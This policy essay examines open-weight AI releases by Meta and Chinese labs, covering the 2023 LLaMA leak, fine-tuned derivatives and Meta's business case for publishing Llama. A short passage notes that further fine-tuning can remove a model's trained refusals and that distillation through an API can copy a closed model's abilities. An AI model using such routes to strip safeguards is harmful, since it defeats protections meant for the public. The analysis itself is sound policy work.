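# Open-weight AI releases by Meta and Chinese labs: chosen or forced?

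## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and when is their spread forced?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Since 2023 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, has published the weights of many of its Llama models. The Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba and the Chinese startups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have also published model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private.

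People who doubt that anyone can control AI often cite these published models as evidence. How well the models support that view depends on why they became available. Many developers may have been close to developing the same abilities, so that one of them was bound to publish, or a particular company may have given away something that would otherwise have stayed private for years.

### What a holder of weights can do

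A language model splits a prompt into short pieces called tokens, converts them into numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The model then produces a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real text and slightly adjusting every weight to reduce the error, repeated an enormous number of times. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

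All that money produces a file that costs almost nothing to copy. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and Cottier calculates in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* that they fill about 350 gigabytes.

Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model offline without the developer knowing. Small models fit on a laptop, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Not everyone who can download a model can use it.

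A holder can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at a task such as legal drafting or at a minority language. This produces a derivative model. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, which changes its weights, so further training can undo that tendency. A filter on the developer's own servers doesn't protect a copy running on someone else's. Users sometimes weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning that looked harmless had this effect. A holder can also pass the file on to others, altered or not.

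Customers of a closed model get none of this. They reach it through the developer's app or through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider can read the requests, block them, change the model overnight or close the account. Once the weights are public, the developer can neither monitor use nor withdraw access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these among five properties of downloadable weights that it takes from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues.

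Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open source software comes with its source code, from which programmers can rebuild it, and a licence that lets people use it for nearly anything. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code private, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot recreate it from scratch. Some licences also restrict use, as Meta's Llama licences do, though DeepSeek released its R1 model under the very permissive MIT licence. Such restrictions may not be very effective. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence forbids.

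Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and opening it fully. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, and later authors have refined the scale. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloads open to everyone from gated ones, where the developer gives the weights only to approved applicants.

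| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted app | Use through one app or site | Access, filters, monitoring | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Use from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Access, filters, monitoring | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Gated release | Weights, for approved applicants | Who gets the first copies | The first LLaMA (Meta) |
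| Open-weight release | Weights, for anyone | Licence terms, if enforceable | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | The means to retrain the model | Licence terms, if any | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The big step is from API access to gated release, because other people then hold complete copies of the weights. Gating works only as long as every approved applicant keeps the files private, and the first LLaMA leaked in 2023.

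### The argument that control cannot work

"Open frontier models will exist," declares Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an investor's case against restrictions. (The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date.) Many people hold some version of this view. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. The knowledge of how to build a capable model spreads to many developers.
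2. At least one of them will publish the weights of such a model.
3. Nobody can recall published weights.
4. Therefore control over who has the capability cannot work.

Premise 1 has good support. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the core techniques are well known, that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rival states can match the frontier within months. Toner stresses in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once someone has reached a given level of performance, reaching it again gets dramatically cheaper each year. But knowing the techniques is not enough to build a model. Cottier studied nine models roughly similar to GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* and found that developers were held back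 mainly by access to compute, the processing power needed for training, and then by expertise.

Few people dispute Premise 3. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people have already saved.

Premise 2 is a different sort of claim because it predicts what people will decide. The prediction is more plausible when many firms can build the model, since if one of twenty releases it, the other nineteen cannot prevent its spread by refusing. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect limits on diffusion, the spread of a capability to people its first developer does not control, to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. But a forecast about firms is easy to mistake for a law of technology. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticizes essays by the heads of OpenAI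 and Anthropic for making particular companies' technical and commercial decisions look like the inevitable course of history. Those essays concern the arrival of very advanced AI rather than the publication of weights, but the same mistake is possible here.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "control" means. Premises 1 to 3 come close to ruling out keeping a capability from everyone permanently, but they leave open whether it could be held back for eighteen months while hospitals and power companies repair their software. Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation for much the same reasons as premise 1 gives, but values delay as an "adaptation buffer" in which to build defences. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but still sees a use for export controls at the right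 chokepoints.

### Three senses of "forced"

Someone who says the spread of open weights was forced may mean that secrecy is technically impossible. Weights leak, spies steal them, and other labs work out the same methods. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires part of the other's ability. They can do this without seeing a closed model's weights, by sending it a very large number of questions through its API and training on the answers. If these routes are fast and reliable, a developer's decision to stay closed makes little difference.

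Or the claim may be about competition, meaning that a firm that keeps its models closed loses customers, staff or standing to firms that publish theirs. Baidu, the Chinese search company, looks like an example. Its chief executive had been among China's most vocal advocates of proprietary models, yet in June 2025 it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) cite the reversal in *Beyond DeepSeek* as a sign of competitive pressure. This pressure is real but unusual, because it consists of other firms' choices. Baidu could have kept its models closed and accepted the losses, which would have been smaller if its competitors had done the same.

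The spread of weights is forced in the political sense when no government will stop publication. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, describes Senator Richard Blumenthal reasoning that because AI is inevitable, attempts to pause or curb it are unfeasible. Such a belief can help make itself true. It also confuses what a government cannot do with what it does not want to do. Webster is confident that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider the releases so far an unacceptable risk. Even an open letter in favour of open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), describes AI as confronting the United States with a choice.

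In practice, a release can be forced in one sense but not in another. A company might face ruin if it keeps its weights private, so competition forces the release, even though a single government order could have kept every such model private.

### A test, with an invented case

All three senses imply a prediction about how much later an equivalent model would have become public if one actor had decided differently and everything else had stayed the same. The spread was forced, as far as that actor is concerned, if the model would have been public at about the same time, and chosen if it would have been public years later or never.

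Alder, Birch and Cedar are imaginary firms, the first two in one country and Cedar in another. Alder publishes a model on 1 March 2030. Birch has an equally good one and would publish it on 1 May whatever Alder did, and Cedar would follow on 1 September. Nobody else can afford to train an equivalent until costs fall, and a group of universities then publishes one on 1 March 2032.

| Decision changed | First equivalent model public | Delay |
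|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its weights private | 1 May 2030 | 2 months |
| Alder and Birch's government bans publication | 1 September 2030 | 6 months |
| All three firms agree to hold back | 1 March 2032 | 24 months |

Alder's managers can truthfully say that their decision hardly mattered. Birch's and Cedar's managers have an even stronger case, since withholding either model alone would have changed nothing after 1 March. Yet together the three firms brought the capability forward by two years. A government's influence falls between that of a single firm and that of all the firms together, because it can bind every firm on its territory but none abroad unless other governments join in.

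Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, supplies some arithmetic for this. Someone denied a model gets an adequate substitute by whichever route comes through first: independent development, theft, distillation, a competitor's release. Suppose the routes are independent and route *j* succeeds at a constant rate λ<sub>j</sub> per year. Then the expected wait is

1 / (λ<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>) years.

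If four rivals would each take two years on average (a rate of 0.5 per year), the expected wait for the first of them is six months. With three rivals the wait rises only to eight months, and with one it is two years. The formula assumes that no single event affects several routes at once. A government ban can do that, so the formula suits a single firm's decision better than a state's.

Commey also counts the wait separately for each kind of user. An intelligence agency that can steal weights may have a substitute long before a small software company does, so a public release may change much more for the company than for the agency. Adequacy also depends on the task, so any claim that two models are equivalent has to name the task. A model might replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

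"Everything else fixed" means that the other firms' resources and motives stay the same, but the estimated delay should include how those firms would have reacted if Alder had not published. If Birch had planned to publish only to answer Alder, or had built its model from Alder's weights, Birch's date would have changed too, and the true delay would be more than two months.

Release dates alone don't show whether a model's spread was forced. The GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, and even with that paper available, Meta took 23 months to release an equally good model, OPT-175B. Applicants for its full weights needed approval. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have discovered either a model of GPT-3's ability or the scaling laws behind it in about 6 months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. A range that wide is normal for this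 kind of estimate. The estimate covers only discovery, so any wait for a public copy would be additional.

Risk assessors use a related idea, marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what already exists. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model that replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds very little. The baseline for marginal risk is what is available on release day, whereas the counterfactual test also considers what would have become available later. The choice of baseline matters for Birch, whose model adds almost nothing on 1 May only because Alder published in March. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a run of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

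No particular number of months separates forced spread from chosen spread. Two months is probably too short for most defenders to do anything useful, and two years is long enough. Six months may or may not be enough, depending on the capability and on who is preparing for it.

### Releases and release policies

Premise 3 applies only to weights that are already public, so a company that has published five models can still withhold the sixth. Companies have changed course in both directions. Baidu began releasing weights, while Alderson noted in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Meta had so far withheld the weights of its Muse Spark models and that Alibaba was increasingly releasing models first, or only, through its API.

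Whether such a change comes in time depends on what it is meant to prevent. If Alder stops publishing in 2031, its 2030 model stays in circulation, and other people can add abilities to it by further training. The halt therefore does not reduce the risks from that model. It does keep the 2031 model's abilities out of circulation, but only for as long as Alder can keep the model secure and no other developer publishes an equally capable one.

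## How did the 2023 LLaMA leak happen?

Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved applicants, but about a week after it began taking applications, someone put a copy online for everyone. People often describe LLaMA as an open release from the start, partly because Meta's own wording was loose. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the announcement of 24 February, begins by saying that the company is "publicly releasing" the models. It mentions only later that the licence is non-commercial and that access is granted case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the accompanying research paper, also described the models as "released openly". Everyone could download the code for running the models that day, but the code is useless without the weights.

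The models came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and outsiders had good reason to want them. Touvron and colleagues found that the 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth as many weights. It also ran on a single GPU, the type of chip AI developers use to train and run models. Touvron and colleagues judged that no earlier open model, including BLOOM, could compete with the best private ones.

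### From an application form to a torrent

Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, Meta emailed approved applicants a signed link for downloading the complete weights.

At least one recipient evidently passed the files on. Tech Newsday reported in *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) that a user named "llamanon" posted a torrent of the 7-billion- and 65-billion-parameter models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Most accounts date the post to Friday 3 March, though Tech Newsday put it on Thursday evening, Indian time.

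Someone then opened a pull request on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A pull request is a proposed edit that any user can submit, and this one proposed adding the torrent link to the page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Visitors could therefore find the link in the request without Meta's approval.

The best first-hand account comes from Shawn Presser (shawwn), an independent researcher who later posted the text of a 6 March interview with The Verge. Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already downloaded. One contained the leaker's own download link from Meta, which still worked and was far faster. Presser shared it on Twitter, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. It was then around 2 a.m., and Presser, who was at a party with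 friends, went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. The new link went viral. In notes on the download script, Presser argued that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professionals, and that determined people could get the weights from the torrent anyway.

Presser is a good source on the copying but was guessing about the leak itself. Presser thought the leaker was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by checking the link against its records.

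Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but that Meta still believed in its release strategy (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Meta began asking hosting sites to remove copies. On 20 March an agent for the company sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's repository (Meta, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023). GitHub applied it to that repository and its copies, 403 in total. Presser's repository contained a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves, and the torrent had been circulating for 17 days when the complaint was sent.

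### What the leak shows

Nobody had to break into Meta. The company had sent complete copies to many outsiders, and a leak is likely in that situation even if nearly all of them are honest. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With 1,000 recipients and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, that comes to 63%. With 100 recipients it is about 10%.

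Those numbers are invented. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023 to ask, among other things, how many people Meta had actually approved and by what criteria (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They granted that open models can help safety research and competition, but thought the leak was predictable and the protections "seemingly minimal". They also complained that Meta's documents included measurements of bias but did not consider the consequences of a public release.

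The claim that Meta vetted applicants poorly rested mainly on how quickly the model leaked. That evidence is indirect, since a careful process can also let through one dishonest applicant. Presser's account supports the claim better. The leaker's link was in a public torrent, and Meta disabled it only after Presser had advertised it.

The leak is much weaker evidence that companies cannot keep weights secret. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were offering their newest models only through apps or an API. Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak. Meta had similar options, including two that the senators asked about, API access and a "sandbox" (a restricted environment on Meta's own machines).

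| What Meta could have done | Effect on the risk of a leak | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an API | No outsider holds the weights | Little or no view of the model's internals; results hard to repeat if Meta changes the model |
| Run a sandbox | No outsider holds the weights, though researchers can run experiments on them | Queues for Meta's computers; Meta can see unfinished work |
| Approve far fewer people, after stricter checks | Lower, but not zero | Long waits; small or little-known groups miss out |
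| Alter each copy slightly so that it identifies its recipient | Some deterrence; no help after a leak | Almost none |
| Hand out only the small models | The largest models stay private | No study of the strongest models |
| Publish only the paper | No outsider holds the weights | Researchers must use weaker open models |

Meta said it shared LLaMA because restricted access kept researchers from understanding how and why such models work. That objection is fair for an ordinary API but weaker for a sandbox, where researchers could have examined and fine-tuned the models. Meta would have borne most of the cost of a sandbox. Experiments in the following weeks suggest that this cost would have been small for one university team, though it might have been substantial for hundreds.

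### What people built on LLaMA

At first many people who tried LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser traced the trouble to Meta's sample code, which picked words too randomly and had no penalty for repetition. Presser thought better settings brought the output close to GPT-3's.

Most people also lacked the hardware. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program designed to run LLaMA on a MacBook. It used quantization, which means rounding each weight to a shorter number. The files Presser copied used 16 bits per weight, or 235 gigabytes for about 117 billion weights. At 4 bits, the smallest model shrinks from about 13 gigabytes to about 3.4, small enough for an ordinary laptop's memory, with some loss of accuracy. A day after the release, Willison imagined thousands of hackers finding out what they could do with such a model at home, in *Large language models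 are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. The program came without weights, and in April one contributor, justine (2023), was still telling new users to request them from Meta.

LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained the released versions to follow instructions. A Stanford team did so in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), published on 13 March. The team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five team members, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. A week before Alpaca's publication, Presser had guessed that a home version of ChatGPT was about a year away.

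Vicuna followed on 30 March. A group from several universities spent around $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score. The team called the evaluation "non-scientific", and GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics.

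Alpaca and Vicuna could both have appeared without the leak, since academics were among the people Meta meant to approve. The Stanford team thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and asked it for guidance on publishing Alpaca's weights, which suggests that the team had nothing to hide about how it got its copy. The leak mattered more for people outside institutions, who could now repeat the Stanford recipe at home without asking permission.

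A few hundred dollars paid only for fine-tuning, the last step in making the language model. The table compares the GPU-hours for fine-tuning with those that Touvron and colleagues report for training the base models.

| Base model | GPU-hours to train it | Chatbot | GPU-hours to fine-tune it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 82,432 | Alpaca | 24 | about 3,400 to 1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 135,168 | Vicuna-13B | about 190 | about 700 to 1 |

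The Stanford figures imply a price of up to about $4 per GPU-hour, and Presser put it at around $2. At those prices, training the 7-billion-parameter model once would cost roughly $165,000 to $330,000, and the 65-billion-parameter model, which took just over a million GPU-hours, would cost $2 million to $4 million. Those amounts cover only the final training runs. Meta estimated that developing the whole family took 2,048 GPUs about five months, which would cost roughly $15 million to $30 million at the same prices.

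Alpaca's training examples came from a second expensive model, made by OpenAI. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, did not expect it to change the competition between AI companies. He told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model "is still a key bottleneck".

### The Google memo

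A Google engineer drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Luke Sernau, whom Fortune (2023) identified as the author, circulated an essay inside Google in early April. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the full text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a warning that it was one employee's opinion and that the firm disagreed with it. Sernau argued that neither company had a lasting advantage, because outside developers were improving open models faster and far more cheaply. He also argued that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and that Google's tight control over how people used its models was "a fiction".

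Sernau's best technical argument concerned low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model with less compute. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA leaves a *d* × *d* matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *d*), whose product is added to *W* as a correction. This requires learning 2*dr* numbers instead of *d*². In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, *d* is 4,096, so with *r* = 8 each such matrix needs about 66,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. Sernau correctly pointed out that people can make these corrections in hours, stack them, and share them separately from Meta's weights, but anyone using a correction still needs *W*.

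The same gap affects his most striking comparison. He wrote that open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The $100 covers only fine-tuning. Adding Meta's training run for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA brings the total to somewhere between $270,000 and $540,000. That is still much less than $10 million, so he had a point about small models. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Touvron and colleagues reported 46.9% for that LLaMA model and 69.3% for Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM. An evaluation based on the general quality of chat answers can easily miss this difference.

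Sernau wrote that much of the innovation was built on Meta's leaked model, and he called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its technology for free. But he thought the community no longer needed LLaMA, because on 28 March the chip company Cerebras had released models that it trained from scratch. However, he compared those models only with earlier imitations of GPT-3, not with LLaMA, and the Cerebras models also existed because a company had paid for them and decided to give them away. His evidence supports the claim that improvements are cheap and spread quickly once somebody has released a good base model, but it doesn't establish that companies will keep releasing good base models.

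### Did the leak lead to Llama 2?

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with publicly downloadable weights, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. This release came after the leak, but that alone does not show that the leak caused it.

The documents offer little support for that. In February, before the leak, Touvron and colleagues announced that they planned to release larger models. Days after the leak, Meta said it would not give up its open research practices, according to Guzman's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). *Llama 2* (2023) presents the "open release strategy" as a way to spare other companies the cost and carbon emissions of training. This suggests that Meta would have kept sharing models in some form. It doesn't explain why Meta went from sharing them with approved applicants to sharing them with everyone, the step the leak might have influenced.

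The leak could plausibly have pushed Meta toward more open releases. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that it had left Meta "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it. Meta may have decided to drop its application form because it stopped only people who obeyed the rules. Managers may also have noticed the free improvements that Sernau described. These are conjectures about motive, and the order of events cannot confirm them.

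The leak's effect depends on whether Meta would have released Llama 2's weights without it. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent. If Meta would have released the weights then anyway, the leak made weights of LLaMA's quality public at most four and a half months earlier. If Meta released them because of the leak, the effect was larger, and its size depends on when another developer would have published a model as good.

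## Why did Meta give away its Llama models?

The leak may have influenced the release of Llama 2 in July 2023, but it cannot explain why Meta kept publishing weights until April 2025, as its largest public model grew from 70 billion weights to 405 billion. Mark Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an open letter, on calls with investors and in interviews. Most of them concerned Meta's own business, and he was frank about what would make him stop.

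### The releases and their licences

| Release | Date | Weights | Main licence terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | Up to 70 billion | Very large companies need Meta's permission; nobody may use it to improve other language models |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | The same, plus duties to credit Llama |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | Up to 405 billion | Very large companies need permission; duties to credit Llama |
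| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109 billion (Scout) and 400 billion (Maverick) | As for Llama 3.1, but with no rights for people and companies based in the EU |

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg called the largest version of Llama 3.1 the first open model at the frontier. At 16 bits per weight, it fills about 810 gigabytes, so few people could run it on their own machines. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* reported that 25 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, would offer it through their cloud services.

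The Llama 4 models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights. Meta did not release Behemoth alongside Maverick because Behemoth was still in training.

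The best-known term in Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. Only that month counted, so a smaller company that later passed the limit kept its rights to that version. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) described the licence as open to everyone except really large rivals. Meta kept the clause in its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

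Zuckerberg gave a milder explanation to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024, saying Meta wanted cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to share their revenue if they resold Llama. That explains only part of the clause, which also covers a very large company that uses Llama only in its own app and exempts a small cloud company that only resells it. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune that Meta seemed to want some control over who used the model and for what. Meta probably also meant the clause to keep Llama away from large rivals.

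Meta was less consistent about other AI developers. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 banned anyone from using the models or their outputs to improve a different language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, shows that Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1. Developers could then distil Llama into their own models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Meta relaxed this rule but kept its limit on huge platforms, as one would expect if it wanted developers to adopt Llama widely and worried more about other platforms than about other labs.

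The Llama 4 terms were stricter in Europe. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* does not give people who live in the EU, or companies based there, the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. These include Scout and Maverick. Europeans may still use products that other companies build on them. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" about the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder.

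### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published his letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", on the day Llama 3.1 came out. He argued that open models were good for developers and the world as well as for Meta, and that closing American models would not keep them from China, because China could steal them. He gave four main reasons why releasing the models openly was in Meta's own interest.

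Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's technology. Meta's apps run largely on phones whose software Apple and Google control, and his letter complained about Apple's fees, its "arbitrary rules" and the features it had blocked. Siegler, in *Mark Zuckerberg's "Thoughts on Open Source AI"*, was struck that Zuckerberg named Apple so directly. Zuckerberg had told Patel that the blocked features upset him more than the fees did. He feared that a few companies with closed models would, like Apple, end up able to decide what Meta could build.

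This is a good reason to build a model but not, by itself, a reason to publish one, because a private Llama would have protected Meta from OpenAI's terms just as well.

The letter's ecosystem argument is meant to fill that gap. On the July 2024 call, Zuckerberg said that other people write tools for a model, find ways to run it more cheaply and design chips to suit it, but only if many developers use it. His favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published the designs of its servers and data centres. Manufacturers standardized on those designs, volumes rose, prices fell, and he says Meta saved billions of dollars. He told Patel that if outsiders made Llama 10% cheaper to run, Meta could save billions again, since it expected to spend tens of billions or more on AI.

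The comparison works better for some contributions than for others. A faster way to run Llama, such as Gerganov's llama.cpp, can help everyone who runs it, including Meta. A version that a law firm fine-tunes on its own contracts probably does nothing for Meta's apps. Under the licences, people own the modifications they make and don't have to hand them over, so Meta benefits only from work that others choose to share. Zuckerberg gave no figure for how much Llama's outside contributors had saved the company.

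He also argued that Meta gave up little by publishing, because competition was so close that no model offered a great advantage over the next best. Platformer's Casey Newton likewise found most of the leading companies' products indistinguishable. Siegler thought the argument was good for the moment but expected the race to slow down eventually. The argument supports publishing when a company is level with its rivals or behind them, but it would have favored keeping the weights private if Meta had pulled well ahead.

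The remaining reason, on which much of the business case depends, was that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away did not undercut its revenue.

### Why cheap models suit an advertising company

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When ink gets cheaper, people print more and want more printers. A company that earns its money from printers therefore gains from cheap ink and might even give ink away, though doing so would ruin a company that sells only ink.

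For Meta, AI models are like the ink:

1. Meta earns money when people spend time in its apps and advertisers pay to reach them.
2. Models can help with both. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023 that they could make the apps more engaging, produce images for advertisements, and answer customers' messages for tens of millions of small businesses that cannot afford staff to do it.
3. The cheaper models are, the more people and businesses will use them in these ways.
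4. Publishing a good model pushes prices down, because any cloud company can host it and competition keeps the charge close to the cost of the hardware.
5. Meta loses little when the price falls, because it sells hardly any model access.

For a company that does sell model access, the price that falls at step 4 is the price of its own product.

Poplar and Quince are two imaginary companies. Poplar earns $100 billion a year from advertising and spends $10 billion a year running AI models. It could also sell access to its best model for $1 billion a year. Quince has no advertising. It sells $10 billion of model access a year and spends $4 billion running its models. In this example, when either company publishes its model, the price of access to it halves, customers buy the same amount as before, and outside programmers cut the company's running costs by 10%. Cheap models also raise Poplar's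 advertising revenue by 1%, but Poplar loses $0.5 billion of advertising to rival apps that use its model.

| Yearly effect of publishing ($ billion) | Poplar | Quince |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price for model access | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| Lower running costs | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| More advertising | +1.0 | 0 |
| Advertising lost to rival apps | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +1.0 | −4.6 |

Publishing earns Poplar $1 billion a year and costs Quince most of its $6 billion profit. The table omits the cost of training because each company has paid it whether or not it publishes.

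Whether Poplar should publish depends on how much model access it could sell each year. If that amount is *M*, publishing costs it *M*/2 in lost sales and brings in 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = $1.5 billion from everything else. Poplar should therefore publish only while *M* is below $3 billion. Above that, it should keep the model private, even though advertising would still provide about 97% of its revenue.

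Now suppose that a third company is certain to publish an equally good model. Whatever Poplar and Quince do, the price of access will halve and rival apps will have a good free model. Publishing therefore no longer costs either company anything. Poplar still gains $1 billion if outsiders work on its model, and Quince gains $0.4 billion. Companies that expect others to publish have much less reason to hold back their own models, so the expectation can be partly self-fulfilling.

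Meta's real position in 2023 resembled Poplar's. Its apps took in $133.0 billion, of which $131.9 billion came from advertising, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). In June 2024, a month before the letter, Meta estimated that generative AI would bring in more than $2 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of its 2023 advertising revenue. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025) summarized the estimate from court papers in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright lawsuit by authors. The Daily Star's *Meta's Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals* reported from the same case that Llama itself brought in some of Meta's AI revenue, through a share of what hosting companies earned from the models. Zuckerberg had already told Patel about such deals and did not expect them to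 be Meta's main business.

The lawsuit also revealed a much larger forecast. PPC Land reported that Meta expected generative AI to earn it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over a decade. Some of that may be extra advertising revenue. But if Meta expected much of it to come from selling AI directly, it was planning to become more like Quince, and its reasons for publishing its models would weaken as the plan succeeded.

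Relying on advertising also isn't enough to make a company publish its best models, since Google earns most of its money from advertising and kept its best models closed. Zuckerberg's explanation in the April 2023 call (Rev, 2023) was that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and want to keep the software behind it to themselves, while Meta had "different incentives" because it had no cloud business to protect.

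### What Zuckerberg told investors and Dwarkesh Patel

That call took place less than two months after the leak and three months before Llama 2, so Meta's business case for openness predates Llama 2 but not the leak. Zuckerberg said that Meta would benefit if the industry standardized on its tools, and that he expected Meta to help build an open ecosystem for basic models, though not everything would be open. Stratechery, a newsletter on technology businesses, judged at the time that Meta saw an opportunity in open source but was not yet sure how to use it.

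Zuckerberg made the case to investors in more detail in February 2024. He said outside scrutiny would make the software safer and cheaper to run, a common standard would make it easier to bring other people's innovations into Meta's products, and open work would help the company recruit. He also said publishing would do little harm, partly because other open models would be available "anyway" and partly because competitors could not copy Meta's own data and products. The letter made mostly the same arguments but said more about the benefits to everyone else.

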